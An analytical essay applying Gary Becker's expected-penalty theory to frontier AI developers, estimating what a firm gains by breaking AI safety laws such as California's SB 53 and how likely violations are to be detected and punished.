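# Expected-penalty deterrence of frontier AI developers

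## The theory of expected penalties and the firms it is applied to

Expected-penalty deterrence means discouraging people or companies from breaking a rule by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. The expected penalty is the size of a sanction multiplied by the probability that the violator incurs it. A $100 million fine that one violator in ten pays has an expected value of $10 million, and a firm that cares only about money will break the rule if doing so brings in more than that. Economists have applied this reasoning to theft, tax evasion, pollution and price-fixing. It is now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments have begun to write rules for them that carry fines.

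### Becker's inequality

The theory goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that lawbreakers need no special psychology: a person commits an offence if its expected utility (its value to that person, averaged over the possible outcomes) exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The essay, which Becker (1974) reprinted in a volume edited with William Landes, writes the expected utility of an offence as

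EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money and p is the probability of conviction. The offender keeps Y if nothing happens and Y − f after a conviction. Now assume that the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters and not the spread around it. The expression shrinks to Y − pf. Subtract what the firm would have earned by complying, and what remains is a bare inequality. The firm violates when

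G > p × F

G is what the firm gains from the violation beyond what it would have gained by complying, and F is the sanction. Here p is the sanction probability, the chance that a violation is detected, proved and punished and that the penalty is collected. Becker measured p as the ratio of convictions to offences, which is already lower than the chance of getting caught but doesn't account for whether a convicted company pays.

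Suppose a developer would earn $6 billion by complying with a rule and $16 billion by breaking it, so its gain from the violation, G, is $10 billion. If the probability of a sanction, p, is 0.25, a $30 billion fine has an expected value of only $7.5 billion, and the firm still gains $2.5 billion on average by breaking the rule. The fine must exceed $40 billion (10 ÷ 0.25) to make the violation unprofitable on average. If p halves, the required fine doubles to $80 billion.

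Deterrence is much easier in more ordinary regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to Indian data-protection fines, using illustrative numbers. Compliance costs a company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). A company that defects risks the maximum fine of 250 crore plus 100 crore in lost reputation, and the joint probability of a breach and a sanction is 0.15. Defecting therefore costs 52.5 crore on average, about five times what it saves, and a probability of about 3 percent would be enough to deter the company. But the example counts only the saved compliance cost as the gain from defecting. If the gain were 400 crore, even a certain penalty would not deter the company, because the fine and lost reputation total only 350 crore.

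Becker's evidence that the inequality describes real behaviour came from ordinary crime. Becker cites two studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that used data from US states on seven felonies, from homicide to car theft. They found fewer offences where conviction was more likely or punishment heavier, and the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. These findings support the general shape of the theory, but they apply to boards of directors only by analogy.

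### Paying for harm and preventing the act

A fine can serve two quite different aims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One aim is to make the violator pay for the harm. The fine then equals the expected harm divided by the sanction probability, H ÷ p, so that the firm pays H on average. The firm will still violate whenever its gain, G, exceeds H, and on this view it should, because the violation creates more value than it destroys. Becker favoured this approach, with the cost of catching the offender added to the fine, and applied it to antitrust law. A cartel charged for the damage it does will dissolve if the damage exceeds its profits. If a restraint of trade does more good than harm, the firms will continue it and pay a fine that compensates everyone else, so nobody has to decide in advance whether the restraint is harmful on balance.

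The other aim is to stop the act altogether. The fine then no longer depends on the harm, and it has to exceed G ÷ p, the gain from the act divided by the probability of being penalized.

The gap between the two can be wide. Take a violation worth $10 billion to the firm that raises the chance of a $20 billion accident by ten percentage points, so that the expected harm is $2 billion:

| Sanction probability | Fine that covers the expected harm | Fine that prevents the violation |
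| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2 billion | above $10 billion |
| 0.25 | $8 billion | above $40 billion |
| 0.05 | $40 billion | above $200 billion |
| 0.01 | $200 billion | above $1 trillion |

At a sanction probability of 0.25, the harm-based fine of $8 billion leaves the firm $8 billion ahead on average, so it commits the violation. If the expected harm were $50 billion, the harm-based fine would be $200 billion and would prevent the violation. The two aims therefore lead to different results only when the gain exceeds the harm that the regulator manages to count. The limit on what the regulator can count matters a good deal for AI, because estimates of the harm from a rare disaster are mostly guesswork.

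A ban should be enforced with the prevention-based fine. A legislature that prohibits an act has decided that it should not happen, and a fine that lets firms pay to do it anyway defeats the purpose. In Becker's analysis, too, the best punishments are high enough to eliminate all offences in the limiting case where every offence does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing.

A duty of care, by contrast, allows the activity and accepts that some risk will remain, but requires the firm to take reasonable precautions. The legislature's findings in Senate Bill 53, California's main AI safety statute (text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), refer to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A harm-based fine fits that standard because it pushes the firm to spend a dollar on precautions wherever that dollar prevents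 more than a dollar of expected harm.

Duties to publish and report are hard to classify as either bans or duties of care. A missing incident report rarely hurts anyone by itself, so a fine based on its direct harm would be tiny, but the missing report may hide evidence of a much larger harm. It seems more sensible to treat these duties like bans, because nobody is better off when a company pays a fine instead of disclosing an accident.

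Becker accepted that a fine is a price. One of his footnotes describes a cartoon of a police car with a sign that charges five dollars for each mile over the speed limit and invites drivers to pick a speed they can afford. A commenter on *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seriously asked whether a company could do something similar under the California law, paying $1 million each time it is caught and continuing to ignore the rules. If it could, that would not be an objection to a harm-based fine of the right size, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban.

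### High fines and rare enforcement

Since only the product p × F matters to a risk-neutral firm, a government can achieve the same deterrence with many combinations of p and F. A 25 percent chance of losing $40 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected value of $10 billion. The first requires enough investigators, auditors and courts to catch a quarter of all violators, while the second requires hardly any. Becker concluded that, because policing uses up resources and a fine only transfers money, society does best to let p fall towards zero and raise the fine to match. If offenders dislike risk, the argument is stronger in his model, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than a certain fine of the same expected value would.

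Later economists, notably A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, have collected the reasons not to combine very large fines with a low chance of punishment. Violators have limited wealth, and the part of a fine that exceeds it deters nobody. Risk-averse people suffer from bearing the risk of a large fine, and this harm occurs in practice because some people commit violations even under good enforcement. Courts make mistakes, and larger fines make those mistakes more harmful. Most people also think it unfair to ruin one violator while ninety-nine others go free.

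Becker himself raised a further objection. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, so the probability of conviction, p, falls as the penalty, F, rises, and the expected penalty, pF, may not grow at all. This looks like a serious problem for deterring frontier developers, because it is hard to picture a court taking $1 trillion from a company for skipping a safety test.

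### Who the frontier developers are

Legal definitions of a frontier developer usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using a company's total annual spending on AI research or compute instead, so that the rules would apply to the company and its conduct as a whole.

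Few companies qualify on any of these tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. China also has six leading firms, by the count in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and an American fine may not reach them.

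The California statute requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Illinois goes further on testing. Its bill requires an independent audit of safety practices every year, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that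 aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

Limits on training itself are still proposals in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines one, modelled on aircraft certification, that would bar a firm from starting a training run above a compute threshold until a regulator authorises it. Of the rules discussed here, this kind is closest to a true ban, and violating it could bring a firm the largest gain.

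### The race, and why it strains the theory

A race here is a competition in which much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. The nearer reward is commercial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the industry as racing aggressively for shares of a growing market, and says the industry's leaders talk about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) in existential terms. The more distant reward is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Lawfare describes a contagion effect in which one company's careless practices weaken the others' incentive to be careful.

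Frontier AI developers have short leads over their competitors. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. If a violation saves a company a few months, that may be most of its lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this effect on penalties in a model of two players racing to general AI. The leader is liable for the whole social cost of a disaster, meaning the loss to both players. Nobody can collect after an existential catastrophe, so the liability takes effect earlier, when a developer deploys a system without a safety certificate. In principle, this makes the leader as cautious as a benevolent planner would be. Yet if the loser of the race keeps almost nothing, the leader may still rationally forfeit the full sum to gain dominance. A harm-based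 penalty set at the right level can therefore fail to stop the deployment, because it leaves the reward for winning intact.

Frontier developers are also a hard test for Becker's theory because it models the number of offences in a large population and calculates how many society should tolerate. With only five or ten firms, a single company that misjudges the odds or likes risk can decide the outcome.

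The gain may also come only once. A polluter faces the same choice every year, so both the firm and the regulator learn the true value of p. A developer that reached transformative AI through a violation might never face the choice again, and the regulator would have no second chance to deter it. *Certified Safe* predicts that the incentive to evade the rules will be especially strong as immensely valuable AI comes within reach.

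Even a penalty that satisfies the inequality removes only the motive to cheat, not the ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies a related condition to countries rather than companies, reports that at the detection rate where secret cheating stops being worthwhile, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

### What the inequality takes for granted

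The bare inequality is simple because it assumes a lot. For frontier developers almost every assumption is open to doubt:

- The firm can put a figure on its gain. Nobody has a reliable price for a few months' lead towards transformative AI.
- The sanction probability is known, and the firm cannot change it. Becker already noticed that well-paid offenders facing prison spend money on planning, lawyers and appeals to bring it down.
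- Lawmakers can set the fine as high as the formula requires, with no sanction cap in a statute or a constitution.
- The penalty arrives at the same time as the gain, so that a fine ten years from now weighs as much as one today.
- The firm can pay. Becker conceded that fines cannot do the whole job when the harm exceeds what the offender owns.
- Money is the right currency for the sanction. A fine leaves the developer in possession of the model that it built by breaking the rule.
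- The violation is a single yes-or-no act, although a company can exceed a compute limit by a little or by a factor of a hundred.
- The firm is risk-neutral and wants profit, not the fulfilment of a mission.
- The firm decides alone, and its gain does not depend on whether its rivals comply.
- The firm stays within reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a laboratory under a supervision contract, faced with a stop that puts years of work at stake, could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. A statute reaches further than a contract, but a company can leave its territory too.

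## What a developer gains by breaking a rule

A company that breaks a rule gets a somewhat better chance of reaching transformative AI first. It already had some chance while it was complying, so the gain, G, in Becker's inequality should include only the value of the improvement. Using the whole prize of the AI race would overstate G and make any fine seem too small to deter.

### The marginal gain

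Call the firm's chance of winning the race q. Let W be what the company is worth if it wins and L what it is worth if it loses. A firm that complies can expect, on average, qW + (1 − q)L. A violation that raises q by Δq, and also brings in extra money R directly, makes that average higher by

G = Δq × (W − L) + R

W − L is the value of winning, or how much better off the firm is in first place than behind. R is the revenue that the violation lets the firm earn sooner, minus the cost of serving the customers who pay it. R also includes saved compliance costs, which are usually small. The formula leaves out gains that aren't money and holds rivals' behaviour fixed.

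Suppose winning is worth $2 trillion and a violation raises the firm's chance of winning from 30 to 35 percent. Ignoring R, the gain is 5 percent of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. If the probability of a sanction is 0.5, the fine must exceed $200 billion to deter the violation. Treating the whole prize as the gain would put the fine above $4 trillion, twenty times too high. Even $200 billion is about what Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

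Managers would find it easier to estimate how many weeks a violation saves than how many percentage points it adds to their chance of winning. A toy model can convert weeks into points. In the model, two firms race, and the gap between their finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. A firm that expects to finish about six months behind its rival has a 30 percent chance of winning, and saving about seven weeks raises that to 35 percent, a gain worth $100 billion. If the standard deviation is 24 months, the same seven weeks add only about 2.5 points for a firm that starts at 30 percent, and the gain falls to $50 billion. If it is 6 months, they add about 10 points for such a firm, and the gain rises to $200 billion. Saved time is therefore worth more when finishing dates are easier to predict, which is one reason to expect firms to be more tempted to break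 rules late in the race than early.

The second term, R, is easier to estimate. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, releasing it a month early would bring in an extra $1.35 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing, at about 44 percent, so roughly $600 million of that would be gain.

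This assumes that the month's sales are additional. If the customers would have bought the same amount a month later, the firm gains only by having the money earlier. That still has some value to a developer. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure. A dollar counts for more on that measure the sooner it arrives.

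### What the prize is worth

Investors have put prices on two of the leading developers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, the largest public offering in history (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). Two weeks earlier OpenAI, which is still private, had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The other three developers in the table below are parts of larger companies, so their AI businesses aren't traded separately.

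The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Those for the others come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) and Meta (2026). Fitzgerald collected the capital spending plans of Alphabet and Meta.

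| Developer | Valuation | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Spending on computing and other capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $17 billion | $901 billion in commitments, half of it due by the end of 2030 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $10 billion | no published accounts |
| Google DeepMind | part of Alphabet | $127.6 billion for Alphabet, of which cloud computing $30.7 billion | $195–205 billion for Alphabet in 2026 |
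| xAI | part of SpaceX | $7.6 billion for SpaceX's AI segment | $16.4 billion for the segment in the quarter |
| Meta | part of Meta | $64.6 billion for Meta | $135–145 billion for Meta in 2026 |

The spending gives another rough estimate of what a head start is worth. Meta plans to spend an average of nearly $12 billion a month. If breaking a rule advanced its AI programme as much as an extra month of that spending would, the violation would be worth up to that amount. The true figure is lower, because much of the equipment also serves Meta's advertising business and keeps some resale value.

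These sums describe companies that sell chatbots, coding agents and computing capacity. Transformative AI would be worth far more, though economists disagree widely about how much. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), calculated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, over a similar period. Neither estimate covers machines that can do nearly all human work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to value such machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimated that using AI to raise the whole world to a rich country's standard of living would be worth about $13,500 trillion in today's money.

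No company would keep all of that. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations since the 1940s, with most of the rest going to consumers. The same share of Russell's figure would be about $300 trillion, though this is a very large extrapolation. Raising the chance of winning that amount by one percentage point would be worth about $3 trillion, twice what Anthropic was worth at its listing.

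### What a valuation can and cannot show

A company's valuation is an average over the futures that investors consider possible. In the notation above, it equals qW + (1 − q)L. This is one equation with three unknowns, so a regulator can't work out from the share price how much a developer gains by raising its chance of winning. Suppose that Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, has a 30 percent chance of winning. If losing would leave it worthless, winning must make it worth $5 trillion, and five extra percentage points of probability are worth $250 billion. If losing would leave it worth $1.2 trillion, winning makes it worth only $2.2 trillion, and the same five points are worth $50 billion.

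A developer's share price also moves too much to reveal the effect of one violation. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). According to EconoTimes, they were back at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, around the time the company joined several stock indexes. That rise added about $500 billion to the company's value. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10 percent in one evening after its October results, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The fall erased around $420 billion, based on the share count implied by Alphabet's earnings per share. Swings this large would hide a $100 billion gain from a secret violation. Alphabet's price is even less informative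 because Google Search brings in about half of its revenue.

When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026, PitchBook calculated that justifying the price would take revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. That revenue is four to nearly six times the October run rate. With a margin below 35 percent, the company's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent. A violation that protected the margin, or kept growth on this path for another year, could therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even without assuming transformative AI.

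Valuations also indicate how much investors expect developers to gain. If investors thought Anthropic had even a 1 percent chance of capturing a $300 trillion prize, that chance alone would be worth $3 trillion, but they valued the entire company at half that. Either they consider the outcome very unlikely, or they expect governments to tax or seize the proceeds, or they haven't priced it. Deterrence is still difficult because investors don't decide whether to break the rule. A chief executive who believes the company could capture $300 trillion will compare the fine with that amount, whatever investors think.

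### Whether the winner takes all

The value of winning, W − L, depends as much on what the losers keep as on what the winner gets. People who call the AI race winner-takes-all assume L is close to zero. If first place is worth $2 trillion and second place $1.5 trillion, the gain in the worked example drops from $100 billion to $25 billion, and the necessary fine drops from $200 billion to $50 billion.

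The best argument for the assumption is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a firm with a three-month lead builds a system that triples the speed of research. In the three months before its rival has a similar system, the leader does work that would previously have taken nine. The rival is still three months behind, but has three times as much work to catch up on. If each better system speeds up research further, even the gap in time may grow, and a lead that looked trivial could become permanent. The effect is weaker where computing power for experiments limits progress, because faster researchers help less and a follower with more chips can still overtake.

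Money may also compound a lead. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) lists the first mover's likely advantages as market share, easier access to capital and possibly dominant geopolitical leverage. Anthropic's results fit the first two. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It took 55 percent of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, and that growth helped it raise $119.5 billion by selling shares.

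Yet the same year is awkward for the theory, because Anthropic was not the first mover. OpenAI was, and Anthropic overtook it on revenue, as Dina noted in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). OpenAI's sales then stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below its own quarterly projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Still, $50 billion a year is a very comfortable way to lose. (OpenAI's high valuation proves less than its sales do, since a firm with an even chance of taking everything would also be worth a great deal.)

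Followers keep entering the race, including Meta, which launched what it calls its first frontier model in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's AI segment earned nine times as much in that quarter as a year before, partly by leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Renting machines to the leader is a hedge, because the follower makes money when the leader does well. Alphabet has a similar hedge. It owns stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, so losing to Anthropic would hurt it less than losing to OpenAI. 凤凰网 reports that these stakes brought Alphabet a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026, followed by a loss of $8.7 billion in the third.

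Imitation shortens whatever lead remains, because a follower can read published research, hire the leader's staff or train its model on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by six or seven months in cyber capability, so a leader can charge monopoly prices for that kind of work for at most that long. A violation that saves seven weeks may bring seven weeks of better products but no lasting advantage.

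The remaining possible gain is strategic power, which could in principle be worth more than any market. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that general AI would not give a country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. Defenders can use decoys, randomise their movements and keep systems off the network, and an attacker cannot rehearse the actual attack. If a huge lead in AI doesn't let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, it won't let a company rule the world by itself. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when the belief is wrong. The same applies to a developer's board, so a firm that wrongly thinks the winner takes all will break rules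 that a better-informed firm would obey.

Commercial evidence suggests that second place has been worth a large fraction of first, so the value of winning seems well below the full prize for the products of 2026. The research speed-up could raise that value, but nobody knows by how much. A regulator setting a penalty in advance might reasonably use the low figure for ordinary releases and a much higher one for training runs that could automate research.

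### The same fine against different violations

The gain from breaking a rule varies far more between violations than between developers. The table below compares three violations, assuming that winning is worth $2 trillion and the probability of a sanction is 0.5. The amounts by which each violation raises the chance of winning are guesses.

| Violation | Added chance of winning | Earlier revenue and saved costs | Gain | Fine that prevents it |
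| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping a published safety report | none | $20 million | $20 million | above $40 million |
| Releasing a model a month before tests are complete | 0.1 points | $600 million | $2.6 billion | above $5.2 billion |
| Training above a legal limit | 5 points | none | $100 billion | above $200 billion |

A $10 billion fine has an expected value of $5 billion here. That is 250 times the gain from skipping the report and nearly twice the gain from the early release, so it deters both. But it is only a twentieth of the gain from the oversized training run, so the firm can treat it as another training expense.

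The early release earns $600 million in immediate sales, and the other $2 billion of its gain comes from a slightly better chance of winning. The chance improves because the release may win customers who would have signed with a rival. The improvement is small because the developer has already trained the model, and selling it a month sooner doesn't bring the next one forward by a month. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon, blames this sort of competitive pressure for the corner-cutting already visible among AI companies. Training above a limit may bring in nothing for a year, and all of its value comes from a better model later. If second place is worth $1.5 trillion, the gain from the training run falls by three quarters, to $25 billion, while the gain from the early release falls by a little over half, from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

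The figure for the skipped report holds only if the report would have revealed no violation. Suppose it would have exposed the illegal training run, and that skipping it lowers the probability of a sanction for that run from 0.5 to 0.3. If the fine for the run is $200 billion, skipping the report saves the company $40 billion on average. If the probability of a sanction for not reporting is 0.5, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $80 billion to deter the omission. A small fixed fine for missing reports therefore deters only companies with nothing to hide.

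### A winner beyond the law's reach

So far the firm has faced the same fine whether it won or lost. But winning might put it beyond any penalty. Suppose that a winner never pays. The expected penalty is then not p × F but

p × (1 − q) × F

where q is the chance of winning after the violation. In the original example q is 0.35, so the fine must exceed $308 billion instead of $200 billion. For a frontrunner whose violation lifts its chance from 85 to 90 percent, the gain is the same $100 billion, but the fine must exceed $2 trillion. The company most likely to win is the hardest to deter.

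Worse, once a firm has broken a rule, the fine encourages it to race, because winning would cancel the fine as well as bring the prize. If the fine is $308 billion and the firm has a 50 percent chance of paying it after a loss, winning saves an expected $154 billion on top of the $2 trillion prize. That gives the firm more reason to break the next rule.

How a company could escape in this way is less clear than the arithmetic. Open defiance is hard to picture while its data centres, staff and power supply are in a country with police and an army. It is much easier to imagine a government that doesn't want to punish the company. If officials believe that the winner's system keeps their country ahead of China, or if ministries and banks already run on it, they may waive the fine or settle for a token sum without any threat from the company. Imposing the penalty before the race is over avoids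 this problem, because the firm pays while it is still one competitor among several.

### A catastrophe that destroys the prize

Some violations raise the chance of a disaster that would leave nothing to win. This risk lowers the firm's own gain from violating, as a fine would, but doesn't necessarily deter it. In the earlier example, a violation raises a firm's chance of winning $2 trillion from 30 to 35 percent, and the losers get nothing. Complying is worth $600 billion on average and violating $700 billion. If the violation also carries a 5 percent chance of destroying everything, its value falls to $665 billion. The gain from violating shrinks from $100 billion to $65 billion, so the firm still violates.

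The developer would keep breaking the rule until the chance of catastrophe reached one in seven, about 14 percent, when the expected value of its $700 billion would fall to $600 billion. It would go that far because it counts only its own stake. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A one-in-seven chance of a disaster of even that size is an expected loss of about $2.3 trillion to everyone else, while the developer gains at most $100 billion.

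Companies that are behind tolerate more risk. A laggard that could double its chance of winning from 5 to 10 percent would accept up to a 50 percent chance of ruin, because it has little to lose. Firms are far more careful when second place is valuable. If losing leaves the firm with $1.5 trillion, the 30 percent contender gives up the violation once it adds more than about 1.5 percent to the risk of catastrophe. The firm will be less careful if it thinks a careless rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

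## How likely a violation is to be detected and punished

The worked examples so far use convenient values for the sanction probability, p, such as 0.25 or 0.5. The real value depends on several steps, and a company may escape at any of them, so a developer can expect to be caught but not penalized.

### From discovery to payment

The sanction probability is a product of five factors:

p = detection × proof × prosecution × judgment × collection

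Each factor is the chance of clearing that step for a case that has cleared all the earlier ones. Suppose a regulator discovers 60 percent of violations and can prove 70 percent of those it discovers. It brings a case against half of the provable violations and wins 90 percent of its cases. If every company that loses pays in full, then

p = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19

The developer will probably be caught, but the chance that it will pay a fine is less than one in five. To deter a violation worth $10 billion, the fine must therefore exceed about $53 billion. A legislature that used the probability of detection instead of the probability of punishment would set the fine just above $17 billion, making the expected penalty only about $3 billion.

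If all four figures are ten percentage points lower, p falls by roughly half, to about 0.10. Perfect detection would raise p from 0.19 to only 0.32, while prosecuting every provable case would raise it to 0.38, so a regulator in this position should hire lawyers before it hires more inspectors.

The step most likely to fail differs between violations. The earlier calculations assumed p = 0.5 for all three violations. The table below replaces that figure with guesses for each step, and again assumes that developers who lose their cases pay the full penalty.

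| Violation | Gain | Detection | Proof | Prosecution | Judgment | Sanction probability | Fine that prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping a published safety report | $20 million | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.16 | above $123 million |
| Releasing a model a month before tests are complete | $2.6 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | above $29 billion |
| Training above a legal limit | $100 billion | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 | above $529 billion |

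The fines needed for deterrence are 2.5 to 6 times as high as before. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but a prosecutor may not think the violation is worth a lawsuit. Incomplete testing is hard to detect from outside the company, and experts can disagree about what complete testing would have involved.

Treating each step as a yes-or-no event is a simplification. Many cases end in a settlement, and paying 40 percent of the maximum fine costs a company as much on average as a 40 percent chance of paying all of it. Courts can also overturn a regulator's decision. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled most of a 2009 decision against the chipmaker Intel, including the entire €1.06 billion fine.

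### How often other corporate offences come to light

Nobody has measured how likely AI developers' violations are to be detected and punished, because the laws are too new. The best evidence on detection comes from price-fixing and accounting fraud, which companies also try hard to hide.

Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied 184 price-fixing conspiracies that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. They modelled the birth and discovery of cartels as random events and estimated from the cartels' lifespans that the chance of discovery was at most 13 to 17 percent a year. The figure is an upper limit because the sample contains only cartels that the government caught, and the ones it never found were presumably better hidden.

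An annual detection rate compounds, so longer violations are more likely to be discovered. At 15 percent a year, a cartel that runs for five years has a 56 percent chance of discovery, but a violation that lasts three months has only a 4 percent chance. A training run may well be that short. This comparison somewhat understates regulators' chances, since an illegal training run leaves behind a model, electricity bills, computer logs and many employees who worked on it, all of which an investigator can find after the run has ended.

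Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and regulators examined them unusually closely. The economists compared how often frauds surfaced at these companies and at similar companies that had used other auditors. They assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, so the true share could be lower.

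An earlier study by the same economists of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies found that employees exposed about 17 percent of the cases and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the responsible regulator, about 7 percent. If AI is similar, detection will depend heavily on staff, customers and victims. Staff at a frontier developer know a great deal, but many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Rewards for informants could offset this disincentive.

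These rates are a reasonable starting point for violations inside a laboratory, such as skipped tests or undisclosed training. They are too low for breaches of duties to publish, because outsiders watch the few frontier developers far more closely than they watch an ordinary cement company.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling a fine deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the chance of paying it. But in two 2013 reviews of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of punishment. Concentrating police in high-crime areas reduces crime, while lengthening sentences that are already long does little. Nagin limited the finding to apprehension. There is much less evidence that raising the chance of conviction after an arrest has the same effect, so the finding supports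 investment in detection but provides little evidence about the other steps.

The size of a penalty may matter more to companies than to individual offenders. Many offenders act on impulse, don't know the penalties and care little about the distant future. A developer has lawyers who know the maximum fine and managers who plan data centres years ahead, so a larger fine should influence its board more than a longer sentence influences a burglar. However, a company can lose customers and staff because of an investigation, just as an arrest hurts a person before any trial, so detection deters a little even if no fine follows.

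Studies of firms suggest that seeing a penalty imposed is an important deterrent. In a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was serious. Sally Simpson and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on corporate crime more broadly and found mixed results for single measures and clearer effects when authorities combined several, such as inspections with penalties.

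Frontier AI developers have almost no enforcement record from which to estimate p, the probability that a violation is detected and punished. The first few cases will shape every developer's estimate, and those furthest along are in California.

### The missing risk tiers

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston told *Fortune*. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that compares what AI companies promise with what they do. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

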